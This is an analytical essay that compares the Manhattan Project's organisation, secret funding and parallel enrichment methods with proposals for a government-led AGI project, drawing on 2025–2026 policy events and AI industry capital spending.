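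Machine tools took even more improvisation. Early in 1944 Los Alamos wanted seventy immediately, but manufacturers quoted four to six months. The liaison office could have asked the War Production Board to divert tools from other programs, but that would have hurt those programs. The office learned that the Navy was canceling aircraft contracts at the Brewster plant on Long Island. It posted an officer inside to stop anyone else from removing the tools and had Army trucks waiting. Although the project was the most urgent in the country, the office still negotiated with the other claimants until it had all seventy.

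Groves depended even more on the scientists' judgment. On an early visit to Chicago, he asked how much material a bomb would need and how accurate the estimate was. The scientists said it was right to within a factor of ten. In his interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, he compared this to asking a caterer to feed between ten and a thousand wedding guests. He could not get a better estimate by ordering one, so he had to plan factories around a range that no engineer would normally accept.

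During the same visit, Groves found five proposals for cooling the reactor and got everyone to agree by lunchtime to drop three. Helium was the favorite, but the project later went back to water. Groves defended the episode by saying that engineers needed something definite to work on. That is reasonable, but the episode also shows that his authority could end an argument without settling the technical question.

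Groves also could not conscript companies. He wanted the chemical firm DuPont to build and run the plutonium plant, so he appealed to its managers' patriotism and told them of the president's interest. They resisted before agreeing. His authority depended on Roosevelt's backing, without which he would have had to compete for steel like any other general. Roosevelt ordered again in December 1942 that the project have the highest priority.

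### What the government could use over AI

No American official now holds a comparable position over AI. The government does have laws that would supply parts of it.

The closest match to the priority rating is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Its priority system, which includes the DX rating that the US-China commission requested, requires companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them first. The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities.

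The act also lets the government lend money or commit to purchases to expand production, and give companies some protection from antitrust law when they make approved agreements to cooperate. The antitrust protection would matter to any plan for competing AI companies to pool their work. The government can also demand information from industry. President Biden relied on that power in October 2023, when he ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

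It is much less clear that the act would let an official run an AI laboratory. Priority orders work best for things a company already sells, because under the current rules a supplier may refuse one for an item it does not supply or a service it cannot perform. The government could probably get priority access to an existing AI service. Ordering a company to train a new kind of model, with researchers the government chose, would require a much broader reading of the law.

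Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. It can prohibit the export by refusing the license, or it can attach conditions. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so these controls can restrict how an AI company works with foreign staff and customers even when nothing is shipped across a border.

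### The access framework and the forced withdrawal

In June 2026, the government showed how far this power could go. An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

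An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice. The argument is a good one, because a company that has watched the government remove a competitor's best products for nearly three weeks will not treat the next request as optional, whatever the executive order calls it. Companies can start seeking permission even if the government rarely refuses it.

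Unlike a normal licensing system, though, the arrangement does not give companies published conditions against which they can check their compliance. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the government is applying a consistent safety standard or bargaining with each company separately.

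### Blocking a model and directing a project

The withdrawal was a strong use of government power, though of a different kind from Groves's. The Commerce Department could keep two finished models from customers, but its order did not put a federal official in charge of what Anthropic trained next, which methods it tried, or how it divided its computing power between research and paying users, which are the sort of decisions Groves made every week.

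The Commerce Department's position in June was closer to that of the War Production Board than to Groves's. The board could hold up a factory by denying it materials, but it did not design the factory's product. Groves's early win on priorities gave him a way around the board, but his power to direct the bomb project came from his appointment and the contracts.

Those contracts would be hard to reproduce. The bomb plants existed because the government had ordered them, and it was their only customer. When an OSRD contract expired, Groves could write the next one on Army terms. The leading AI companies have investors and commercial customers, and they already control their own research. An official appointed to lead an American AGI project would not inherit expiring contracts that could be used to take over that research.

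The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in the autumn is a group of senior officials with other duties, so it looks more like the Top Policy Group than Groves's office and does not obviously fill the gap. It can settle disputes between departments and put pressure on companies. The government took two models off the market without contracts that gave it control of the work, ownership of the companies, or a new law from Congress, but it would also need one of these to direct research as Groves did.

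## How was the bomb paid for, and is money what AI development lacks?

Groves could write contracts on the Army's terms because the Army had the money. The bomb cost about $2 billion, and most of Congress never knew what the money was for. AI companies openly raise far more than that from customers and investors, so they might not need a government to copy the wartime funding.

### Hiding the money

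The War Department first paid for the project with money that Congress had voted under other headings. Robert Patterson, the under secretary, described the arrangement to Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (25 February 1945). Some of the money came from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers, and the rest came from a fund called "Expediting Production", which Patterson supervised. When the department asked for more, he and General Marshall told a House subcommittee, in closed session and off the record, that the totals were so large because of a secret project, which they described only in general terms.

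By 1944 officials worried that the work was going too slowly and that Germany might be ahead. They decided to ask Congress for money specifically for the bomb, but to tell only a few of its leaders. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who pieced the episode together from Army records, diaries and memoirs, described it in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Stimson, Marshall and Bush met the House leaders, including Speaker Sam Rayburn, who later said he had never heard of Bush before. The senators had a separate meeting. One of them was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going.

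The officials asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage questions about it. Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production". The committee's report explained the item with a vague paragraph about modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who challenged it. Only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. One of them apparently told a reporter, but Rayburn saw the two talking and told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the story never ran.

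The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) dates this "blank check" to February 1944. The leaders knew what they were buying. Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended the Senate meeting, recalled his astonishment at hearing that a single plane would drop a bomb of such power. The report therefore goes too far when it repeats the view of Groves and others that the leaders "remained completely in the dark". They did, however, have little way of judging the price. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, and by the end of 1945 the project had spent nearly thirteen times as much.

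### Congress gets restless

A year later, Patterson told Stimson that members of Congress were becoming impatient, partly because of the project's cost and partly because they could find out nothing officially. By Patterson's figures, the project employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion. Members were hearing from constituents about it, and there were rumors of great waste and expensive housing.

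The department had already turned away a Senate committee and a congressman. The committee, which looked for waste in war spending under Harry Truman, decided to visit the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the department refused. In early 1944 Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House's military appropriations subcommittee, insisted on seeing the project, and Patterson talked him out of it for the time being. Engel was hard to put off, since he regularly inspected military sites at his own expense. According to Edmondson, Engel realized that something unusual was going on at Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in.

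In February 1945 the Expediting Production fund ran short. Patterson asked another House subcommittee, again in closed session, for permission to move other War Department money into it. He gave the total spent so far, declined to answer several questions, and met no opposition. But Engel was by now very angry, so on 24 February Patterson took Groves to meet him and two other congressmen, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth.

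Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and the country's most capable industrial companies were behind it. He also scolded Engel for dictating a letter on the subject to a stenographer. Engel answered that he had a duty to ask what the department was doing with public money and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Much of the conversation was about land, roads and housing, so Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of those costs before the House debated the subcommittee's report that Wednesday. He thought this would satisfy Engel for a while. He also suggested that congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives to tour the main sites. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge, after Roosevelt had approved the trip and, Edmondson thinks, Truman approved it again as president. Groves wrote that the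 visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson has learned to be skeptical of some of what Groves said.

War Department officials were thus willing to let Congress check whether the Army had overpaid for houses, but Congress as a whole never got to consider whether a bomb was worth $2 billion, or whether the project should continue once Germany was losing. This made Groves's job much easier, but it is an awkward precedent for anyone who supports a government AI project on the grounds that elected officials would control it.

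### What the money bought

Brookings, the Washington research institution, put the bomb's cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. The percentages below come from *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013), which uses the same figures.

| Site or purpose | Cost in millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | $390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | $103 | 5% |
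| Los Alamos | $74 | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants, a backup for the reactors | $27 | 1% |

Two of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, K-25 and Y-12, cost $512 million and $478 million. Each cost more than all of Hanford and more than six times as much as Los Alamos.

Research took a small share of the money, even on a generous count. Los Alamos, the separate research line and the laboratory at Oak Ridge together cost $171 million, or 9 percent of the total. The figures for the plants may include some research, but it would have to be a large amount to change this conclusion. Wellerstein also reports that 73 percent of the money went to "plant" and the rest to "operations". The historians who compiled those figures did not define the terms, but he guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-time purchases. He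 concludes that the project was arguably more industrial production than scientific research. Oppenheimer took much the same view in 1945, when he told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

The cost per bomb is also a poor measure, because the government still had the factories after it built the first bombs, and the next one cost much less than the average. Brookings puts that average at $5 billion in 1996 dollars, dividing the total by four bombs, one of them unused.

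The cost was manageable for a country at war. In 1996 dollars, Brookings estimates that the project had cost $20 billion by August 1945, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $3.3 trillion for the entire war. The bomb accounted for about 0.6 percent of U.S. war spending, which helps explain why it was possible to hide.

As with the Manhattan Project, most of the capital spent on AI goes into buildings and machines. But the project's enrichment plants only enriched uranium, whereas AI researchers run their experiments on the same kinds of chips that train the final model and serve customers. Spending on computing power therefore partly funds research. It also gives the owner something to sell, which the K-25 enrichment plant did not.

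### The same effort in today's economy

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the project took 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending in its most expensive year. It gives that year as 1946, while Brookings gives 1944. The percentages fit 1944 better, because they imply that federal spending was around 40 percent of GDP. That was about right at the height of the war, but by 1946 the share had fallen to roughly a quarter.

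Berg and Ho, who work with the research group Epoch AI, put 0.4 percent of GDP at about $122 billion in July 2025. That implies an economy of $30.5 trillion. If GDP is now about $32 trillion, the calculation is:

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

An error of a trillion dollars in GDP would change the estimate by only $4 billion. Using the share of federal spending instead gives a smaller figure, about $70 billion, because the government now accounts for much less of the economy than it did during the war.

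Large technology companies passed both figures some time ago. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the four biggest spenders' forecasts for capital expenditure in 2026, as of late October:

- Amazon: $220 billion
- Google's parent company, Alphabet: $195 billion to $205 billion
- Microsoft: $170 billion
- Meta: $135 billion to $145 billion

The four companies, including Meta, plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion this year, about 2.3 percent of GDP and nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Each company plans to spend more than the project's peak share of GDP would equal today. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter.

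These forecasts have mostly risen during the year. Meta (2026) forecast $130 billion to $145 billion with its second-quarter results and raised the lower end in October, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The four companies spent a combined $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026).

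The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' spending on AI in the United States, because capital expenditure includes things unrelated to AI and some of the facilities are abroad. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and cloud data centers also do a lot of ordinary computing. But if only half of the four companies' total went to AI in the United States, that half would still be nearly three times $128 billion. The total also leaves out spending by other companies.

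A government would find it hard to hide a sum of that size now. The United States still has secret budgets, which the journalist Tim Weiner traces back to the "expediting production" item of 1944. People in Congress told Edmondson that a secret like the bomb would leak today because members would want the attention. She is less sure, since only a few senior members would have to know, and they tend to be discreet. The size of the budget looks like a bigger obstacle than leaks, because a secret program costing $128 billion a year would exceed the entire American intelligence budget of roughly $100 billion. Listed companies also publish their capital spending every quarter, so anyone can learn more about the money going into AI than most congressmen knew about the bomb.

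### What Epoch thought a government could add

The remaining argument for government money is that it could speed up AI progress. Berg and Ho's estimate separates the effect of spending more from the effect of combining what already exists. The training run they projected for the end of 2027, using 2 × 10²⁹ operations, would come about two years ahead of the existing trend.

They reached this estimate in two ways, one of which starts from a budget. They used the peak of the Apollo program, when NASA received about 0.8 percent of GDP, which allows $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumed that a dollar would buy 30 percent more computing each year. The chips would run for 100 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles their output. This comes to 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The same calculation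 with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP gives half as many.

The other route needs no government money. Berg and Ho estimated that the United States already had $99 billion of AI hardware sold by Nvidia, the leading chip designer. They extrapolated Nvidia's sales, which added about $230 billion of hardware a year. By the end of 2027, the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the chip they used as a standard. Running all of them for 100 days would give 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

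American companies were already on course to buy at least as much computing as an Apollo-sized program would. Berg and Ho treat the two amounts as roughly equal and describe the government's budget as in line with the trend in Nvidia's sales. But the companies would not, by themselves, use all the chips on one model.

Pooling alone accounts for roughly one of the two years, because it gives a four- or fivefold gain and the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The rest depends on the project devoting a much larger share of its chips to a single run than companies normally would, and on finding enough electricity for that run in one place.

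Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They assume that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient every year. At the rated power of an H100 server from 2025, 27 million chips would need around 34 gigawatts. They note that American utilities and developers had planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and suggest that the government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority for the necessary equipment. It could also requisition power from plants near big data center sites such as Abilene, Texas. The new generators might cost $8 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

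The estimate is most optimistic about how quickly power plants can be built. Epoch had earlier found that plants above 3 gigawatts take about five years to build, and Berg and Ho simply expect government backing to shorten that. It might, but emergency powers and a willingness to upset people living nearby would help more than money. Berg and Ho mention the wartime evictions as a precedent.

Since July 2025, the companies' spending has grown so much that the assumed government budget of $244 billion is now a third of what four of them plan to spend in 2026. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment. At its third-quarter pace, that share comes to well over $100 billion a year, around half of the $230 billion that Berg and Ho projected for AI hardware in the whole country, although Alphabet's figure includes equipment for other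 purposes and other countries. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027 unless something slows the market down.

A project that began now would also have too little time to accumulate three years of new chips by the end of 2027. It could reach the target on time only by taking over machines that companies have already installed or ordered. Epoch's argument about spending is therefore weaker than it was, but its argument about pooling is as strong as before, provided that the available computing power is still divided among several companies.

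### More money, or the same money in one place

Extra public money would run into shortages. In April 2026 Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described "unprecedented internal and external demand" for AI computing, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned spending to higher memory chip prices. In October Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so it had money it could not spend on time. If a government spent another $128 billion in this market, it would at first mostly drive up prices. Over several years it could pay for new chip factories and power plants, but that is slower than the crash program most advocates have in mind.

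Pooling avoids the shortage, but the chips are already in use. Google's cloud business had a $462 billion backlog of customer orders in April, and a government that borrowed its machines for a 100-day training run would force it to break commitments to those customers. The government would have to compensate the companies or make them accept the loss. Either way, it would reduce the revenue that pays for next year's chips. Berg and Ho do not count this cost, which may be the largest item in a real project's budget.

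The underlying difference between the Manhattan Project and AI development is who wants to buy the product. Only the government wanted atomic bombs, so only the government would pay for the factories. The Congressional Research Service considered this difference when it asked whether the project was a good model for energy research, and found the analogy weak because energy technology had to sell in the market. AI already has buyers, which is why investors have financed most of the work. Public money would make the clearest difference for things that customers will not pay for, such as data centers secure enough to resist a foreign intelligence service, or safety research that no product needs.

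A loss of private finance would also matter, and there are some signs of strain. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of the cash its operations brought in. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Part of the shortfall came from a European fine and from stocking up on chips for sale. Still, a company cannot spend more than it earns for very long unless lenders believe in its plan.

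For now, the companies can pay for this themselves. Alphabet made $26.2 billion in profit that quarter, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." On current evidence, a national AGI project would mainly concentrate what companies already spend, except in a slump. Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), and if the expected revenue failed to appear, the companies would look for ways out of obligations like these. A government that still wanted the data centers would then have to pay for them, much as the Army had to pay in 1942, though it would probably be rescuing half-built projects instead of starting new ones.

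## Why did the project pursue several methods at several sites at once?

Groves spent most of his budget on factories that used different methods to produce fissile material, because he did not know which would produce it first or how much a bomb would need.

On 5 October 1942, the Chicago scientists told Groves that their estimate of the plutonium needed for a bomb was correct only to within a factor of ten, which made it very hard to size a plant. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes an example from Groves's memoir in which an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 pounds to 1,000. A plant making 10 pounds a month would then produce anywhere from a bomb every month to one every eight years.

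That autumn Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as scientists had thought six months earlier. In July 1943 he warned from Los Alamos that the requirement had tripled, Gosling writes. Groves responded by doubling the size of one enrichment plant before the first half was running.

### Conant's horse race

In May 1942 OSRD was considering five methods: three ways of enriching uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. James Conant wrote to Vannevar Bush that anyone who discarded two or three of them at that stage "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He argued that all five looked equally promising but would not be equally quick, since unforeseen delays could put some of them six months or a year behind the others.

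This argument holds even if every method would have worked in the end, because a project that pursues five methods can use whichever finishes first instead of waiting out the delays of a single one.

The delays mattered because Germany might build a bomb first. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* shows that the promising results increased Conant's worry, because if several routes led to a bomb, the Germans would probably find one of them. He thought they might be as much as a year ahead, and that a delay of three months "might be fatal". He also had a political reason to keep several methods going, which was that scientists whose method lost might take their complaints to other leading physicists or to the public.

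When the heads of the research programs met on 23 May, they predicted six bombs by July 1944 but could not agree on how to make them. Conant could recommend one method and risk getting no bomb, or recommend what he called a "Napoleonic" program on every front, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Hershberg thinks he chose the Napoleonic program out of despair at the lack of consensus. The recommendation covered four methods: the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation for uranium, and a reactor for plutonium.

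Conant later played down his own part. When the journalist Stephane Groueff questioned him for *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (1965), he remembered nothing of the meeting and pointed out that the record listed him as not voting. He also noted that the committee had proposed an all-out effort *if* the urgency justified one, and he thought only the president had the information to decide whether it did.

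Running several methods at once is an expensive way to save time. In a 1959 study that Lenfle discusses, Richard Nelson of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, recommended it when too little is known to choose one method confidently and there is no time to try them one after another. If there were more time, Nelson would have paid for more basic research first. RAND's researchers also found that the benefit of adding another method fell quickly after the third or fourth.

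The project's leaders dropped a method once it fell clearly behind. The centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward, had received much of the early money. But the test machines vibrated until their parts failed, and in November 1942 the Military Policy Committee canceled the work. That was probably the right decision for the war, though centrifuges later became the standard way of enriching uranium.

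### How the four remaining methods worked

Three of the four methods that the project eventually used on a large scale enriched uranium. The fourth made plutonium.

**Electromagnetic separation** took place at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge. Machines called calutrons vaporized a uranium salt, gave the atoms an electric charge and sent them through a magnetic field, which bent their paths. The lighter uranium-235 followed a tighter curve, so a receiver in the right position could catch it. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who built the first cyclotron, developed the method by converting one of his cyclotrons. Engineers set the calutron tanks between magnets in large loops called racetracks. "Alpha" tracks enriched the uranium first, and smaller "Beta" tracks enriched it again.

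**Gaseous diffusion**, the method at the K-25 plant, pumped a gas called uranium hexafluoride against a porous barrier. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so a few more of them get through. The advantage is tiny. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238, and the ratio of their speeds is the square root of the inverse ratio of their weights:

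√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

One pass therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. Reaching 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium requires raising that ratio by a factor of about 1,250, which would take about 1,660 perfect passes in a row. Real barriers separate less per pass, which helps explain why the plan of December 1942 called for 4,600 units.

The barrier nearly ruined the K-25 plant. It had to contain millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch and resist a corrosive gas. Nickel was the leading candidate by November 1942, but nobody could make good nickel barrier in quantity. Work on the main building, a U half a mile long, still went ahead in September 1943. By then Groves no longer expected K-25 to make bomb material. He had cut the most difficult upper stages from the design and planned to have Y-12 finish the enrichment. The crude fallback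 for the barrier was to make so much of it that the small share meeting the specifications would be enough. K-25 did not undergo its final leak tests, with barriers in place, until the winter of 1944–45.

**Thermal diffusion** was the simplest of the three methods and needed neither barriers nor magnets. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, put liquid uranium hexafluoride in the narrow gap between two vertical pipes, one inside the other. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. The lighter isotope tended to gather near the hot wall and rise, so slightly enriched uranium collected at the top. The drawback was the steam the process required. In a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column*, Groves estimates that making bomb material by this method alone would have cost at least $2 billion and more likely $3 billion, as much as the whole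 project or more.

**The plutonium reactors** at Hanford were blocks of graphite with aluminum tubes running through them. Operators pushed cans of uranium into the tubes at the front, and river water flowed past the cans to cool them. Neutrons from the chain reaction turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. The irradiated cans dropped out at the back into a pool. After several weeks, when the worst of the radioactivity had faded, remote-controlled rail cars took them away for chemical separation.

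The project's advisers kept changing their minds about the enrichment methods, as Gosling's account shows:

| Date | Judgment |
|---|---|
| July 1941 | The British MAUD Committee backs gaseous diffusion and dismisses the others |
| Early 1942 | Trouble with the barrier pushes gaseous diffusion down the list |
| Autumn 1942 | OSRD's committee considers putting all its money on electromagnetic separation, and Conant talks it out of the idea |
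| December 1942 | A review under Warren Lewis of MIT puts gaseous diffusion first and wants only a small electromagnetic plant |
| Summer 1943 | Groves doubles the electromagnetic plant and gives gaseous diffusion a smaller role |
| Mid-1944 | Even the British have given up on gaseous diffusion |

The last judgment also turned out to be wrong. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a study that includes a history of the calutron, reports that gaseous diffusion was the cheaper method by the middle of 1945 and that the government declared the electromagnetic plant obsolete soon after the war. There were good reasons for each of these judgments, but it isn't clear that any of the favorites would have produced a uranium bomb by August 1945 on its own, because K-25 was too late and Y-12 was probably too small.

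### Why the sites were so far apart

Groves first planned to put the plutonium works at Oak Ridge along with the enrichment plants. By the end of 1942 that looked impossible. The area set aside for plutonium was too small, the enrichment plants would use most of the available electricity, and Knoxville was too close to risk a serious accident at a reactor or separation plant. The Chicago scientists wanted about 225 square miles, with the reactors and separation plants at least a mile apart, nothing within four miles of the separation plants, and towns and highways several miles beyond that.

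In December 1942 Franklin Matthias and two DuPont engineers looked at six places in Washington, Oregon and California. Hanford had a nearly empty plain, power from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams, and the Columbia River. The river mattered because the reactor design DuPont soon adopted needed 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute.

Oak Ridge kept the enrichment plants and a small experimental reactor, X-10, which made plutonium for research. The Army put them in valleys away from the town so that the ridges would help contain an explosion.

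The laboratory at Los Alamos needed far less power and water than a plant. Oppenheimer wanted its physicists to be able to talk freely with each other, and Groves could accept that more easily on a New Mexico mesa that was very hard to reach.

The project was thus spread across several sites mostly because of the physical demands of each process. An AI project would have less reason to spread out. Large data centers are also built where electricity is available, but researchers can use them from another city, and a failed training run does not contaminate the surrounding area.

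### How Oak Ridge finally made its uranium

By the summer of 1944, every method had run into trouble. The first four Alpha racetracks at Y-12 did not run together until April, four months late. By the end of February the plant had made about 200 grams of uranium, only 12 percent of it uranium-235. The first Beta building opened in March and performed so badly that its equipment needed a complete redesign. K-25 had no usable barrier. That summer, Los Alamos found that plutonium would not work in the gun design.

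Oppenheimer then wrote a letter suggesting Abelson's thermal diffusion as a first step. It would enrich uranium slightly, and the other plants would start from that instead of from natural uranium. He did not expect thermal diffusion to make bomb material itself. Gosling dates the letter to late April 1944, while Groves remembered June in his memoir, and Lenfle uses Groves's date.

The suggestion worked because a calutron could handle only so many atoms a day, whatever the mixture. If the share of uranium-235 in the feed rose from 0.7 percent to 1.4 percent, the calutron would collect roughly twice as much of it. A process that was hopeless by itself could therefore be very useful as a first stage.

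Groves knew little about the Navy's work because Roosevelt had told the project to keep the Navy out. He sent a group to see the plant of about 100 columns that Abelson was building at the Philadelphia Navy Yard, and then gave the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson 90 days to bring 2,142 columns into operation at Oak Ridge. The engineers saved time by building 21 copies of the Navy's plant instead of designing a new one. They could also get steam from K-25's power station, which was almost complete, although K-25 itself was not. The new plant, S-50, still missed its deadline. It made small amounts of enriched uranium that winter while construction continued, and was finished around March 1945.

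At first S-50 sent its product straight to Y-12, and so did K-25 when it began producing in January 1945. In February the production committee concluded that the best order was S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. In April K-25 proved able to handle its part. Groves told Stimson that any one of the three could in principle do the whole job but that a combination was best. S-50 was crude but quick to build, K-25 could process large volumes, and Y-12 could reach the purity a bomb needed.

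Y-12 produced about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month in the first half of 1945. The planners had originally aimed for 100 grams a day, or about 3 kilograms a month, though from a smaller plant.

### More than picking a winner

Writers on management had long used the Manhattan Project as the standard example of a parallel approach, in which a manager pursues several solutions at once and later keeps the best. Lenfle thinks this misses the most interesting part. In the summer of 1944, the project's leaders combined competing methods, added one that earlier committees had rejected, and moved people from one line of work to another, as when Los Alamos turned most of its staff to implosion.

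He also explains that the enrichment methods could be combined because all three plants produced the same thing, uranium with more uranium-235 in it, so one plant could use another's output with little change to how either worked. The uranium and plutonium routes had no such connection, and the project had to pursue both to the end. Combining methods also required someone who had authority over all of them and understood how they fitted together. Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few who had both the authority and the understanding.

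Lenfle divides the story into a pure race before mid-1944 and a combination afterward, which is a little too neat. By Gosling's account, Groves had already decided in the summer of 1943 that K-25 would feed Y-12. The crisis added thermal diffusion and changed the order of the plants, but the idea of linking them was already a year old. Lenfle also says that using the diffusion plants to feed Y-12 very probably saved the uranium bomb. That may overstate S-50's contribution, since Gosling describes the early output of both diffusion plants as small and says the Beta tracks still drew on the Alpha tracks too. Still, it is hard to see how the plants could have met the August deadline if each had done the full enrichment alone.

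### Building before the research was done

The project also had to overlap the steps in developing each method. A company usually tests a process in the laboratory, builds a pilot plant, fixes what goes wrong and only then builds the factory. Groves did these things at the same time, a practice now called concurrent engineering. He had used it on construction jobs, but Lenfle writes that nobody had extended it to fundamental research. Groves admitted that the designs rested on "the most meager laboratory data".

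In January 1943 Groves told the Y-12 contractors to have the first racetrack of 96 tanks running by 1 July, although Lawrence's group had not settled the design of the tanks. When the track started up that autumn, the magnets pulled the heavy tanks out of line, welds failed and vacuum tanks leaked. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the track down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. A pilot plant would probably have exposed most of these faults more cheaply.

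The plutonium work shows the value of a pilot plant. The one at Oak Ridge started only months before the main works at Hanford, but its operation showed that the chemical process DuPont had chosen for Hanford was unsuitable for one stage, concentrating the plutonium. Hanford switched to another process for that stage. DuPont had also designed the reactors cautiously, with room for extra uranium, which saved Hanford from a second unexpected problem.

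Y-12's first track was months behind Groves's schedule, but concurrent engineering probably still got it running sooner than waiting for a successful pilot would have. The method replaced a delay before construction with repairs afterward, which cost much more.

Few managers would now choose to work this way. Lenfle and Loch's *Lost Roots* traces the change to the 1960s, when the Defense Department under Robert McNamara tightened control of its projects and the new profession of project management adopted the same approach. Under it, managers define the goal and the system at the start, then go through a series of approvals. If a government agency launched a "Manhattan Project" for AI under its ordinary rules, those rules might therefore prevent it from pursuing several methods at once.

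AI companies already build data centers before they know what models will run in them. This is safer than what Groves did when he built K-25 before he had a working barrier. If one way of training a model fails, companies can use the same chips to try another, but the half-mile-long K-25 plant would have been useless without a barrier.

### Do competing AI companies already supply this?

The unplanned variety among AI companies has clear advantages. As long as nobody knows what works, duplication helps people find out, and rivalry makes each team hurry. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* makes a similar case for overlapping military projects, including those in AI.

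But the companies may be making much the same bet. Nelson distinguished parallel development from duplication, because parallel designs differ. A calutron and a reactor had little in common, so one could fail without the other. The leading AI companies all train large neural networks on enormous amounts of data and then refine them with rewards for good results. Suppose that four approaches each have an even chance of success. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

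1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 percent

If all four depend on the same assumption, and the only uncertainty is a 50 percent chance that it is false, the probability that at least one succeeds is still 50 percent. The AI companies are somewhere between this case and full independence. Their bets look fairly independent on the details of training and much less so on the basic method.

The best argument for a single project is that competing companies cannot combine their methods as Oak Ridge did in 1944. They keep their most valuable results secret, so two companies may repeat the same failed experiment, and nobody can use one company's training method with another's data. In a single project, researchers could share techniques and failures and use one model's output to train another, although trained models are harder to combine than batches of uranium. A single manager could see that a method too weak to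 succeed alone would help as a first step. A merged project would also have more computing power, and Berg and Ho estimate that it would have four or five times as much for its largest training run.

However, common ownership would not guarantee that results would be shared. Conant told Groueff that after the Army took over, he and the physicist Richard Tolman were the only scientists who could visit all the sites. A secret AI project might own the companies' results and still keep them from most of its researchers.

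The same episode at Oak Ridge provides the best argument for keeping several AI companies. The Uranium Committee considered thermal diffusion in 1940 and rejected it, and Bush and Conant concluded from reports in 1942 that it would take too long. The method survived because the Navy was interested in nuclear power for submarines and had its own money, though Bush did encourage the Navy to give it more support in 1943. If the bomb project had controlled all American uranium research, there would probably have been no plant in Philadelphia for Groves to copy. A single AI project would likewise have one set of leaders deciding which ideas deserved computing power. The wartime leaders were very able, but they still changed their favorite method about once a year.

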